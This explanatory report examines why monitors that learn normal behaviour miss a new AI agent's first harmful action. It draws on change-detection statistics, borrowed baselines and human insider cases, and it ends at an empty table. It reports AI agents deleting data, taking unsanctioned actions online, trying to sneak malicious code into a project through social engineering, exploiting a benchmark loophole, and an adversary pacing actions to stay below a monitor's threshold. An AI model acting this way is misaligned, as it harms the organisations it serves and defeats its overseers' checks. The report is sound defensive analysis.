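# Catching a harmful first action from an AI agent with no track record

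## What counts as a first harmful action, and what it means to have no history

Organisations often catch misuse of their computer systems by learning what each user normally does and looking for departures from it. A bookkeeper who has opened forty invoices a day for three years would stand out by downloading the entire customer list one night. This method needs a record of past behaviour. An AI agent (a program built on an AI model that can run commands, send messages or change files) has no such record when it starts work, and it can do some kinds of damage with a single command.

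Suppose a company connects an agent to its live database of customer orders at 9:00, and an engineer asks it to clear out old test data. The agent lists the tables, reads a few rows, and at 9:04 issues a command that deletes a table of real orders. An alarm at 9:05 would be too late to prevent the deletion. Nothing before 9:04 looked odd, because anybody would begin this job by listing tables and reading rows. Nobody can compare the deletion with the agent's usual behavior, because the agent has no history yet.

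The agent had been active for four minutes before the deletion, which was its first harmful action. Security researchers look for precursors, meaning earlier behaviour that might have warned of a harmful act, but those four minutes contained none.

### Agents, insiders and harm in one step

There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, defines one as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or calling outside services. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) adds that the system must reason with some degree of autonomy and act toward goals its user specified. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six national cyber security agencies stress that such systems work without continuous human intervention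 and on objectives that nobody has fully specified. Tools matter most for a first harmful action, because a model without them can give terrible advice about a database but somebody else has to run the command.

A baseline is a statistical description of an actor's normal behaviour, learned from its past actions, such as how many records an account reads in a day or which tables it accesses. Behaviour analytics is security monitoring that scores actions by how far they depart from a baseline. The learning period is the time a monitor needs to collect enough actions to form a baseline. In the example, the learning period had lasted four minutes.

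An insider is a person or program with legitimate access to the system it harms. The official American definition is narrower. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), limits the word to a "person" who has or had authorized access to or knowledge of an organisation's resources. CISA's September 2026 revision of its insider threat guide added material on the use of AI to deceive employees but did not cover agents as possible insiders. Some practitioners already use a broader definition. Rex Booth, the security chief of the identity-security company SailPoint, argued in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026) that the word now includes AI agents operating inside a company. The database agent fits this broader definition because the company gave it the password.

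One-shot harm is harm that a single action completes and that nobody can fully undo. It can be small. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described an AI assistant that, while booking gym classes for its user, removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse the change. Whether a harm is one-shot depends on more than the command. If the company copies its database every minute, the 9:04 deletion disrupts one morning, but if the last backup is a week old, the company loses a week of orders. Leaks are harder to undo, because even though a company can change a stolen password, it cannot take back a customer list that a stranger has seen.

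Few agent actions are irreversible. Anthropic sampled nearly a million actions taken through its public interface, and Claude judged 0.8% of them irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Anthropic could not tell which of the actions were simulated. Only a small fraction of irreversible actions are harmful.

A check for harmful actions can make two kinds of error. Its false-negative rate is the share of harmful actions it lets through, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless actions it flags or blocks. If 10 of 1,000 actions are harmful and the check misses 2 of them, its false-negative rate is 20%. If it also stops 99 of the 990 harmless actions, its false-positive rate is 10%, and a reviewer will find that 8 of the 107 stopped actions were harmful.

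That last figure depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful. If harmful actions were ten times rarer and both error rates stayed the same, fewer than one in a hundred stopped actions would be harmful. A false positive wastes somebody's time, but when a single action can do all the harm, a false negative lets that harm happen.

### Three meanings of "no history"

The phrase "no track record" can mean any of three things, and the available evidence differs a great deal between them.

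An agent may have no history because its model is new. A model's behaviour comes from its weights, the numbers set during training. When a model is first released, only its developer and a few testers have observed the behaviour those weights produce, and all the evidence comes from tests.

More often, a company puts a known model that already has a record into a new deployment. The company writes its own standing instructions, connects its own tools and grants its own permissions, and that combination has no record, even if thousands of other firms already run the same weights.

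Sometimes both the model and the deployment are familiar and only the session is new. The company has run its database agent for six months, but this morning's session starts blank. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, point out that agents by default lack persistent memory between interactions. The company's logs still hold the agent's history, and a monitor can use it even though the agent cannot.

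Otsuka and colleagues make a similar distinction between the identities of a model, a configured agent, and a running instance. They note that one configuration may run as thousands of instances at once. A credential can prove which instance is connecting, but it doesn't guarantee anything about what that instance will do next.

These distinctions blur in practice because an agent's name and account can outlast its underlying model. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (2026) addresses whether an agent has migrated or died when someone replaces its model. It defines the agent by the continuity of its identity, memory and code, so the same agent can persist across models and chat sessions. That definition suits a user who wants an assistant to remember last month's work, but it misleads a security monitor when an account has six months of uneventful history and the model now choosing the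 commands was installed last night.

*Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether an agent's behaviour has drifted after its model is replaced. The method first compares two independent sessions of the unchanged agent to see how much its behaviour varies by itself, which the paper terms replication variance. It then compares the agent's behaviour before and after the model swap, and counts only a difference larger than the replication variance as drift. Until somebody has made that comparison, an operator has little reason to treat six months of logs from the old model as a baseline for the new one.

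Shared accounts cause the opposite confusion by making a new agent appear to have a history. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% of organisations give agents their own identities. Another 45.6% run them on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs, and the rest lend them the credentials of human staff. An agent's first command may then appear in the log under an account with years of activity by others.

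### Why a new copy is unlike a new employee

A new employee also arrives with no record at the firm, and companies have long experience of managing that. They vet the person before giving access, and they call a former employer. What they learn applies only to that person. If an accountant in another city embezzled money last year, that is almost no evidence about the accountant who starts on Monday.

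A new AI agent has the same weights as other copies of its model, so what those copies have done elsewhere is evidence about it. In that respect, the company knows more about its new agent than about any new hire, who has no copies already working elsewhere.

The evidence needs discounting, partly because an agent's behavior depends on context and chance. A copy's good behavior with read-only access to a calendar shows little about how it will behave with permission to delete tables. The six-agency Australian Signals Directorate guidance warns that agents may act differently even when their prompts appear identical, because models choose their outputs partly at random and the agents' surroundings vary.

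A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggests that knowing which model is running helps a lot but has limits. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet, according to AISI's account, quoted in Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026). Of the 19 such actions, 17 came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. But the other 112 runs included no such actions, and an observer who had seen only a handful of those could easily have concluded that there was nothing to find. The conditions were also unusual. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes them as deliberately permissive, with open internet access and some safety filters off.

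Copies that share weights also share faults. The essay *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* observes that problems such as scheming, in which a model hides its own aims behind cooperative behaviour, are more correlated across models with a common training history. That applies to identical copies and, more loosely, to separate models that developers have adapted from one original. Good references for ten copies are therefore much weaker evidence than good references for ten people, and are closer to one reference repeated ten times under slightly different circumstances. If some rare input makes the model delete tables, every copy has the fault, including those that have never received that input. The correlation is also useful, because one copy's failure is a warning about all the others, and a firm can act on it before its own agent has done anything.

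### Four reasons an agent might do it

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a March 2026 engineering post about the company's coding agent, lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action. Any of them could explain why the agent deleted the table at 9:04.

The agent may have been overeager, meaning that it understood the task and was trying to help but took a step its user would not have approved. In a case from Anthropic's internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant only the local ones. The database agent would also count as overeager if it knew the orders were real and thought the table was in the way.

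The agent may have made an honest mistake about what the command would affect. Anthropic's example is an agent that mistakes a shared resource for a test resource. An agent that believed the orders table held test data made this kind of mistake.

Somebody may have hijacked the agent. In a prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a file, web page or other material the agent will read, and the agent follows them instead of its user's. One of the rows the agent read at 9:02 might have contained an instruction to delete the table.

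Or the model may be misaligned, which typically means it pursues a goal of its own. Perhaps the table also recorded the agent's earlier errors, and the agent deleted it to avoid being shut down.

Anthropic wrote in March that it did not currently see misalignment of this sort in practice, though it had seen something like it in artificial scenarios built to put models under pressure. The company reported that in those scenarios, models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to behave like malicious insiders (reprinted in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, 2026). The AISI incident came in July. In its most serious run, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used social engineering to get it approved.

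That may have been misalignment, or the agent may have mistaken a real environment for a test. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), the researchers were not yet sure in August when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. An honest mistake is more plausible in a separate group of incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, where Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access but a misconfiguration had left it online.

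Anthropic assumes in its list that whoever deploys the agent means well. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) sorts harm by the operator's intent, so it also covers people who deploy an agent to attack somebody. Such attacks are a different problem from the database case, in which the company only wanted its test data cleared.

Of the four causes, only misalignment can give the agent itself a harmful aim. With an injected instruction, the aim belongs to an outsider, and the agent is more like an employee fooled by a fraudster. An overeager agent intends its action but means no harm, while an agent making an honest mistake takes an action it didn't intend.

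This affects how evidence about people can be used. CISA counts negligence and accidents as insider threats, including mistyping an address and sending a sensitive document to a competitor. But studies of human insiders mostly concern intentional harm by people who steal for gain or want revenge for a missed promotion or a dismissal. Their findings apply most directly to misalignment, and even there only loosely. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "agentic insider threat" for an agent that acts against human intent because of goals it acquired in training, with no outside attacker. It compares this agent to a loyal, productive employee who has no grudge but has absorbed a slightly wrong version of what the organisation wants.

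### What can stand in for a baseline

A company that cannot wait for a baseline has three substitutes, and the six agencies recommend a version of each. It can test the agent before deployment in an isolated copy of the system, where deleting a table does no damage. It can use staged privilege, which means giving a new agent little access at first, perhaps only permission to read the database, and more as its record grows. It can also install an action gate, which allows or blocks each proposed action before it runs, so the 9:04 command would have to pass a check before it reached the table.

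## Why monitors that learn normal behaviour miss the first harmful act

Many companies already use behaviour analytics to monitor their staff, and extending it to AI agents looks easier than building any of those three substitutes. In *The Insider Threat That Doesn't Sleep*, a post for the security-software company Splunk, Sharad argues that agents need no discipline beyond the one security teams already use for human insiders. That is a fair claim about an agent that has worked for months, although Sharad concedes that agents may fit neither the baselines for people nor those for ordinary automation. A new agent poses a more basic problem, which appears when calculating where to set an alarm.

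### How a baseline monitor scores an action

Somebody first has to choose features, the measurable properties of each action. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) lists typical ones for people and for software accounts. Some record novelty, such as a program reading a dataset for the first time or sending data to a new destination. Others record volume, measured in standard deviations from the account's average. The paper also covers monitors that raise an alarm when an event comes after one it rarely follows. For the database agent, sensible features would be the type of command, the table it touches and the number of rows it changes.

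The monitor then estimates how often each value occurs in normal work. Suppose an agent has issued 1,000 commands, of which 940 read data, 58 changed data and 2 deleted a table. The monitor estimates a 0.2% probability that a given command deletes a table.

The monitor scores each action by how improbable it is, usually as −ln(p), where p is the action's estimated probability. A read scores 0.06 and a deletion scores 6.2. A command that has never occurred would have an estimated probability of zero and an infinite score, so designers assign unseen commands a small probability by convention. This convention affects few actions when the history is long, but it determines every score when there is no history.

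The last step is to set the alarm threshold. Suppose the company will tolerate false alarms on 1% of harmless actions. If past and future harmless actions come from the same distribution, the next one's score is equally likely to take any rank among all the scores so far, so the chance that it exceeds all n earlier scores is 1/(n + 1). After 99 harmless actions, a threshold at the highest score so far gives a false-positive rate of 1% on average. After 9 actions, the rate is 10%. With no earlier actions, it is 100%, because any first action triggers the alarm. The company can avoid this by switching the alarm off until enough actions have accumulated, but then the monitor won't flag the first action even if it is harmful.

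Ninety-nine actions is a bare minimum, because a single extreme score determines the threshold. About one in seven thresholds set this way will have a true false-positive rate above 2%.

*agentnorm*, an open-source Python library for monitoring agents, scores whole runs, each covering one task from start to finish. In its introductory example, the monitor has learned from 300 normal runs. An attempt to smuggle out data trips four detectors because the run touched another customer's data, used an unfamiliar tool, called its tools in an unusual order and returned far too much data. A new version of the agent gets the verdict "no anomaly", followed by a note that this version has no history and that three detectors are uncalibrated. The note is accurate, but a dashboard that displays only alarms would leave it out and show the new version as normal.

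The library raises no alarm here because an earlier set of detectors, which gave newcomers no special treatment, raised one on 100% of known-harmless runs from a real agent it had not seen before. The agent was new, so every tool it used looked new. The fix cut those false alarms to zero, but it also made the library miss bursts of repeated calls from new versions. On synthetic runs from agents with a history, the library caught every planted burst of ten identical calls in a row. It caught such bursts in 0 of 1,000 runs from an unseen version. One detector still works on a new version from the first day because it uses no history. It compares each run with a list of whose data the agent may touch.

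*agentnorm* also warns its user when there are too few runs to support a threshold. A 0.2% threshold needs at least 500 runs. By the same rule, a 1% threshold needs about 100, which is consistent with the ranking argument.

### How long the learning period lasts

A busy agent might take a hundred actions in ten minutes, but these would be a poor sample of its behaviour because they may all belong to one task. Guidance for real deployments recommends a much longer baseline. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies*, a guidance page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, recommends collecting two to four weeks of data on each agent, including how often it selects each tool and how often it hands a task to a human. The stated purpose is to catch gradual shifts, such as a slowly rising rate of handovers, so a few weeks' wait does little harm. However, this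 baseline would not help catch the database agent's deletion of the orders table, because it would not be ready until two to four weeks afterwards.

Agents also change while the monitor is still learning. Hirschberg (2026), in *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection*, a post for the security company ARMO, reports that models, prompts and tools change weekly or even daily. *agentnorm* resets its baseline at each change, because a new prompt or permission alters what counts as normal. If a monitor needs two weeks of observation and the agent changes every week, the learning period never ends. If the operator keeps the old baseline instead, the monitor compares the new version of the agent with the old version's behaviour.

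This method can work well when there are past runs to learn from. In *TraceAegis*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that learns the normal order of tool calls from past runs and checks later runs against it. They tested it in a clinic and a procurement department, each with 1,300 harmless behaviours and 300 abnormal ones. The monitor's F1 score, which combines the share of abnormal cases caught with the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.93 in the clinic and 0.96 in procurement. However, nearly a fifth of the behaviours tested were abnormal, a far higher proportion than any company would expect among its own agents.

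### How many harmful actions pass before the alarm

Suppose the baseline is perfect. Statisticians have studied how fast a monitor can then react for decades, and they call the problem change detection. Observations follow one distribution until some unknown moment and a different one afterwards, and the monitor has to detect the switch without raising too many false alarms.

Two quantities govern the answer. The first, γ (gamma), is the mean number of actions between false alarms. The second, I, is the information per action: take the probability of an action under harmful behaviour, divide it by the probability under normal behaviour, take the natural logarithm, and average over harmful actions. If a harmful action is typically about 7.4 times as likely from a misbehaving agent as from a normal one, I is 2. Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, established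 how the best achievable delay behaves when false alarms are rare:

mean delay ≈ ln(γ) / I

The standard procedure, CuSum (short for cumulative sum), shows why. It adds up the logarithms of those probability ratios as actions arrive, resets the total to zero whenever it turns negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a fixed threshold. Harmless behaviour lowers the total on average, and the chance that the total still reaches the threshold shrinks exponentially as the threshold rises, so keeping false alarms γ actions apart requires a threshold of roughly ln(γ). Once harmful behaviour begins, the total rises by about I per action, so the delay before an alarm is roughly ln(γ)/I actions.

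If γ is 10,000 and I is 2, the delay is 9.2 / 2, or about 4.6 actions. Lorden's measure counts the first harmful action as a delay of one, so the alarm comes at around the fourth or fifth harmful action. That works well against an agent that copies customer records one at a time, since the company loses five records out of perhaps a million, but it is too late to stop the deletion at 9:04. Tolerating a false alarm every 100 actions would only cut the delay to 2.3 actions.

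The formula becomes accurate only as γ grows very large, and Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026), in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, note that no exact formula exists in general. It also describes a worst-case average, and a single very improbable action can push the total past the threshold at once. Moustakides (2014), in *Multiple optimality properties of the Shewhart test*, gives an example in which harmful behaviour shifts a measurement by 6.2 standard deviations. With false alarms up to 1,000 actions apart, the mean delay is at most 1.001, so the monitor almost always reacts to the first harmful action. An agent that normally changes ten rows at a time and then deletes four million could well be such a case, provided the monitor has seen its normal behaviour.

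Mean delay is the wrong measure for one-shot harm, because an alarm after the harmful action comes too late. Moustakides also solved the version of the problem in which only an alarm on the first harmful observation counts. The best rule for that version is the Shewhart test, which flags an observation if its probability ratio exceeds a fixed threshold. The test judges each observation alone, because there is only one harmful observation to draw evidence from.

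How well does the best rule do? Take the textbook case of a measurement that follows a bell curve, with harmful behaviour shifting its average. Moustakides' result then gives these chances of an alarm on the first harmful action:

| Size of the shift | One false alarm per 100 actions | One false alarm per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 standard deviations (I = 2) | 37% | 4% |
| 3 standard deviations (I = 4.5) | 75% | 24% |
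| 5 standard deviations (I = 12.5) | more than 99% | 90% |

Unusual values can be harder to detect in real measurements than in ones that follow a bell curve. The amount of data an agent retrieves, for example, varies enormously from one harmless call to the next. In *agentnorm*'s synthetic tests, with a full history and a 1% false-alarm budget, a single result 10 times its usual size set off an alarm in 4.8% of runs, and one 100 times its usual size did so in 69%.

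All this theory assumes that the monitor already knows the baseline. Tajer and Heydari (2026), in *Probability-Maximizing Change Detection*, extend the one-shot problem to alarms within the first few harmful observations, but they assume that the monitor has the exact distributions of normal and harmful behaviour. Their exact guarantees generally do not hold when those distributions are estimated from data. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) defends the usual assumption of a known baseline on the grounds that in practice there are "usually abundant pre-change samples", but a new agent does not have those samples.

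*Finite-Horizon Quickest Change Detection Balancing Latency with False Alarm Probability* (Huang and Veeravalli, 2025) describes a method that does not require a known baseline of normal behaviour. It assumes that behaviour does not change during an initial period, which the monitor uses to learn what is normal. For a shift of two standard deviations and a 1% chance of any false alarm over 10,000 steps, the paper's formulas give an initial period of about 150 to 300 observations. A company could use fewer if it gave up the paper's guarantee. But an agent whose first action is harmful violates the assumption before the monitor has learned anything.

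### Missing history and one-shot harm are separate problems

The database agent combines two difficulties that often occur apart.

| | Gradual harm, such as a slow leak of records | One-shot harm, such as deleting a table |
|---|---|---|
| **The agent has a history** | The monitor can raise an alarm after a few harmful actions and limit the loss. | The monitor reacts only if the action is very improbable for this agent, and prevents the harm only if it scores the action before the action runs. |
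| **The agent has no history** | The leak continues through the learning period and may become part of the baseline. | The harm is complete before a baseline exists. |

Waiting gives the monitor a history to learn from, but the monitor can still miss a harmful action that resembles past ones. If the company runs its agent for six months and the agent deletes old test tables every Friday, a deletion in the seventh month looks ordinary even when the table holds real orders.

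Many monitors would be too late even if they scored the action correctly. Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a service that analyses an agent's logs separately from the running agent, so that monitoring does not slow the agent down. The service also cannot enrol an agent that has produced no data yet. *agentnorm* scores a run after it has finished. Both designs are reasonable for finding patterns across many runs, but they would report a deletion only after it had happened.

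A long clean record is some evidence that an agent is not prone to accidents. If a fault shows up in one session out of a hundred, six months of daily work would probably have exposed it. The record is much weaker evidence against deliberate harm, because an agent or person with a harmful aim may behave normally until a good opportunity comes. Each action in that period is exactly as likely from a harmless agent, so the probability ratio is 1. Its logarithm is zero, so these actions add nothing to the CuSum total, however many there are.

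Ramtin and colleagues analyse a subtler adversary, who acts harmfully but keeps each action close to normal and knows how often the monitor may raise false alarms. With enough restraint, this adversary can make the detection delay grow in proportion to γ instead of its logarithm. The monitor then takes about as long to notice the attack as it would take to raise an alarm by chance. However, the attacker has to do less damage per action, which is hard when the action is something like deleting a table.

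### Borrowing somebody else's baseline

A new agent with no history of its own could perhaps use another agent's. Hirschberg makes the best practical case for this. Companies often run agents in pods, which are short-lived containers that a cluster starts and stops as demand changes. A pod may run for only minutes or a few hours, while a monitor needs hours or days to learn normal behaviour, so a monitor that starts afresh with each pod spends most of its time learning. Hirschberg proposes attaching the profile to the deployment that starts the pods, so that each new pod immediately inherits weeks or months of behavioural history, with "no learning window". ARMO sells a product that does this, but the argument is sound when only the session is new.

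*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) extends this idea by proposing to compare each agent with a peer group that shares its purpose, framework or role. A recognised authority would vouch for membership, so that an agent could not claim to belong to a more lenient group. Companies could also exchange signed baselines, and an agent's behavioural history would move with it to a new company. AEBA was an individual proposal for an internet standard, had no official standing, and expired in October 2026.

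Comparing a newcomer with its peers is more attractive when they are copies of one model than when they are people. If ten thousand copies of the database agent had cleared out test data at other firms without ever deleting a table that had received a new row in the past hour, the 9:04 command would stand out on the agent's first morning, with no learning period.

Some evidence supports this. *agentnorm*'s detector for data volume raised no false alarms on the previously unseen agent when it drew on the whole population of agents. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) presents a tool that compares groups of agents and shows human reviewers the actions that are unusually common in one group. On Commit0, a benchmark in which agents must rewrite code removed from a project, one model, MiniMax-M2.5, stood out for reading the project's version history, where the original code was still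 available to copy. The tool had not been set up to look for this. Across three datasets totalling more than 63,000 actions, reviewers who followed the tool's ranking found a confirmed case of misbehaviour within about the first four actions they reviewed, 6 to 23 times sooner than with random sampling.

Those reviews took place after the agents had finished, and the borrowed baseline came from runs on the same tasks. Monitoring a live deployment is harder, partly because borrowed history goes out of date as quickly as an agent's own.

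Hirschberg's method for sorting harmless changes from dangerous ones can also miss a new agent's harmful first action. Hirschberg checks whether a change coincides with a recorded deployment, whether the agent's other habits have stayed the same, and whether its use of computing resources is normal. A new agent's first action always coincides with a deployment, and a harmful one, such as deleting a table, can take almost no processing power. The agent also has no earlier habits to compare. Hirschberg would still investigate a change that the deployment does not explain, such as new credentials after an edit to the prompt alone. But when a company first installs an agent, the deployment explains all of the agent's new credentials, tools and data.

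Because copies share faults, a peer group can also make a fault look normal. This nearly happened with Commit0. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the version history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, but four other models also lost 12 to 13 points each. They had apparently benefited from the same loophole, and only the model that used it most had stood out. If all five had copied at the same rate, comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Sharif acknowledges that AEBA similarly cannot detect malicious behaviour that always stays within the baseline. This is less of a problem for rare faults. If only one copy in ten thousand ever meets the input that triggers a deletion, the other copies' records stay clean, and the deletion may stand out as abnormal.

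The hardest problem is that harmless first-time actions look just as new as harmful ones. On its first day, any agent connects to databases, colleagues and services that no other agent has used, because they belong to this company. It helps a little to record actions in less detail, such as "deleted a table" without the table's name, so that the monitor can compare the agent with its peers. But agents that clear out test data delete tables all day, so the 9:04 command now looks routine. If the monitor includes the name, the deletion looks new, but so does the deletion of every test table the agent was supposed to delete. Neither version of the feature captures whether the rows were real orders, which is what matters here. Comparing the agent with its peers can work only if somebody has thought of a better feature, such as how recently the table received a row. Zhong and colleagues report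 the same ambiguity in their results, where many distinctive patterns turned out to be legitimate differences in strategy, and they leave the final judgement to a person.

### Why most alarms would be false

Suppose a borrowed baseline overcomes all of this and performs as well on first actions as a good monitor does on familiar ones. The low base rate of harmful first actions still limits what an alarm can mean. Let b be that base rate, d the share of harmful actions that the monitor flags, and f its false-positive rate. Then:

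share of alarms that are true = (b × d) / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

The numerator is the proportion of all actions that are harmful and flagged, and the denominator adds the proportion that are harmless but flagged.

Suppose a company checks the first action in each of 100,000 agent sessions, and ten of those actions are harmful. If the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones, it catches nine harmful actions, misses one, and raises about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is true, and a reviewer who spends five minutes on each would need about 84 hours to check them all.

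Better detection barely helps, because even a monitor that caught all ten harmful actions would raise only 10 true alarms among about 1,010. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, concluded that under reasonable assumptions the false-alarm rate also limits the performance of software that looks for break-ins. For half of the company's alarms to be true, the monitor could flag only about one harmless action in 11,000. If a 1% threshold needs about 100 observations, a threshold that strict needs about 11,000, all from agents similar enough to the new one to count. The same formula applies to screening people for rare misconduct and to classifiers that judge an action without any baseline.

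A standard way for security teams to handle weak alarms is to wait for more of them. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that when hackers are a tiny proportion of users, the chance that a user who triggers an alarm is a hacker may be no higher than 50%. It proposes waiting-time policies as a middle course between responding to every alarm and ignoring them all. Waiting can work against an intruder who has to keep coming back, but there may be no second alarm after the deletion at 9:04.

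## Cases of human insiders who did harm early or without a recognised warning

Employers were giving new hires access to their systems long before they deployed AI agents, and occasionally a new hire attacks on the first day. KnowBe4, a Florida company that trains office staff to recognise scams, hired such a person in July 2024. Like the database agent, the new engineer had a valid account, a legitimate reason to be there and no history at the firm.

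### Twenty-five minutes at KnowBe4

*How a North Korean Fake IT Worker Tried to Infiltrate Us* (Sjouwerman, 2024) describes a fairly thorough hiring process at KnowBe4, where Sjouwerman was then chief executive. The company held four video interviews on separate occasions, confirmed that the person on screen matched the photograph on the application, checked references, and ran a background check that came back clear before sending the new engineer a Mac.

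The engineer was a North Korean worker using the stolen identity of a real American, and the photograph was a stock picture altered with AI. At 9:55 pm on July 15, security software on the laptop began sending alerts to KnowBe4's security team. The man had used a Raspberry Pi, a pocket-sized computer, to download malware, and he had tampered with files that record a session's history. When the team asked about the alerts, he said he had been following a router guide to fix a slow connection. He said he couldn't take a call, then stopped answering, and the team isolated the laptop at about 10:20 pm.

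Sjouwerman first said that the Mac "immediately started to load malware", and some news outlets reported a data breach. KnowBe4 (2024) explained in a follow-up FAQ that its security software had blocked the malware before it could run. The malware was an infostealer, which collects data saved in web browsers. This was a strange choice for an empty laptop, and KnowBe4 could only guess that the man hoped to find information left by an earlier user.

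Vetting failed. In the interviews KnowBe4 compared the applicant's face with a photograph, but he had supplied both. The background check was probably accurate, but it described the American whose identity he had stolen. Sjouwerman also lists mistakes a more careful employer might have avoided, including inconsistent names in the background check and a possible reliance on emailed references. Impostors who work together can easily fake references. *People, Process, Personas*, a report by the investigations company Nisos on a similar North Korean network, found that the network's members vouched for one another under their false names.

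The security software blocked the malware. KnowBe4 also restricted new staff's access, so the man had email, Slack and Zoom but could not reach customer data, code or production systems (the live systems a business runs on). KnowBe4's review found that he had opened nothing except his own inbox. The restriction would have protected the company's data even if the software had missed the malware and nobody had noticed anything wrong.

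KnowBe4 has not published the rule that triggered the alarm, but it is very unlikely to have relied on the man's past behaviour, because he had only just received the laptop. Security software can recognise many infostealers from their code or from what they try to do, whoever is running them. Similar detection could work on a new agent, but only for actions that would be suspicious from anyone. Deleting tables was part of the database agent's job, so it would not have been suspicious in itself.

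The timing would also have mattered if the new engineer had held a production password. Twenty-five minutes is a quick response for a security team that has to question a colleague late in the evening, but the database agent did its damage in four minutes.

### Recording suspected infiltrators from their first day

KnowBe4's hire acted unusually quickly. North Korea places workers in foreign companies mainly to collect their wages, and many of them do the jobs they were hired for. The US Department of Justice described one scheme that used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 US companies between about 2021 and October 2024. Some workers also steal, and IC3's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026), a warning from several governments, lists theft of cryptocurrency and sensitive information among the dangers.

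Investigators have since given suspected workers monitored computers to see what they do. Nisos had the chance to do this in June 2025, when a suspicious candidate applied to be its lead AI architect. According to Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms*, the résumé contained phrases copied from the job advertisement and listed experience with tools from before those tools existed. An interviewer asked how the candidate's Florida home had fared in a recent "Hurricane George", which the company had made up, and the candidate reported only minor wind and rain.

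Nisos pretended to believe him and posted him a laptop with monitoring software. The camera showed what appeared to be a closet full of other computers. This was a laptop farm, a house where an accomplice keeps company laptops running so that workers abroad can control them and appear to be in the United States. The man, whom the investigators called Jo, then used the monitored laptop to log in to his team's messaging system. NBC News' *He was a perfect hire*, a March 2026 account of the operation, describes him as a hard worker who held three jobs and applied for up to 50 more a day. Jo returned the laptop in September. Nisos had never given him any work, so he had little opportunity to harm the company.

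Two other operations recorded the first minutes in more detail. The earlier one is described in *Smile, You're on Camera*, published in December 2025. The security researchers Eldritch and García posed as an American developer willing to lend out a laptop, which was actually a virtual machine that recorded every click. A recruiter known as Blaze connected and ran a tool that lists a computer's hardware. He opened Gmail, made Chrome the default browser, started a programming tool and searched for "where is my location". The researchers then crashed the machine, and did so repeatedly over several weeks, partly to waste his time and partly to stop him from harming anyone.

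In *Smile, You're on Camera. Part 2*, published in August 2026, Eldritch and García describe how they invented a cryptocurrency startup called Ballena Azul and hired three suspected North Korean developers through a recruiter. They kept their vetting deliberately lax. One developer claimed to live in Texas but sent a Californian driving licence with a hidden watermark from Google's AI image tools.

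On the first day the developers listed the details of their machines and checked where the machines appeared to be located. One of them, Angelo, installed software for controlling his machine remotely. They then looked up how to write the contracts the startup had asked for, struggled to obtain free test currency, and asked ChatGPT for help with broken software. The researchers added to these problems by causing network failures and making the mouse pointer disappear. Eldritch and García report no theft before a colleague posing as the startup's other founder confronted the developers and they left.

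The recordings don't establish that the developers were harmless, because the startup had no real funds to steal, the researchers kept interrupting the work, and a patient thief would have waited for better access. They are better evidence of what a monitor could notice on the first day. Harmless employees also look up a new computer's specifications, but checking its apparent location is more unusual. A company can also forbid unapproved remote-control software for everyone, without needing a baseline of each person's normal behaviour.

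All of these clues concern the worker's identity and location, so they could expose an impostor who never intended to steal anything but would miss a genuine employee who did. An AI agent installed by the company itself usually has no false identity to protect, so it would leave no such clues before deleting a table.

Amazon found an impostor in a similar way. heise online's *Fractions of a second betray North Koreans* describes an administrator, supplied by a staffing agency, who supposedly lived in Arizona. Keystrokes from the worker's laptop should have reached Amazon's servers within a few dozen milliseconds, but they took 110. This comparison requires knowing how long signals take to travel from Arizona, but not how the worker normally types.

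A monitor that learned a new hire's habits did less well at first. LevelBlue, a security company, describes a suspected North Korean worker who joined an organisation on August 15, 2025, and lost the job ten days later. The monitoring software spent the first six days building a baseline, and because the worker consistently logged in from China during that time, it learned those logins as normal. It raised a serious alarm on the seventh day, when a login broke the pattern, and investigators then matched the connection to a service that North Korean workers often use. Hackread's *North Korean Hacker Lands Remote IT Job, Caught After VPN Slip* recommends comparing a new hire's login location with the home address they gave, which a company can do at the first login.

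### When there was a long record

*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) collects failures from armies, banks, bodyguard units and other organisations as lessons for people who guard nuclear sites. Several of the insiders had served for years, but their long records were less help in catching them than one might expect.

| Insider | Was there a history? | Did it contain a warning? | Did anyone use the warning? |
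|---|---|---|---|
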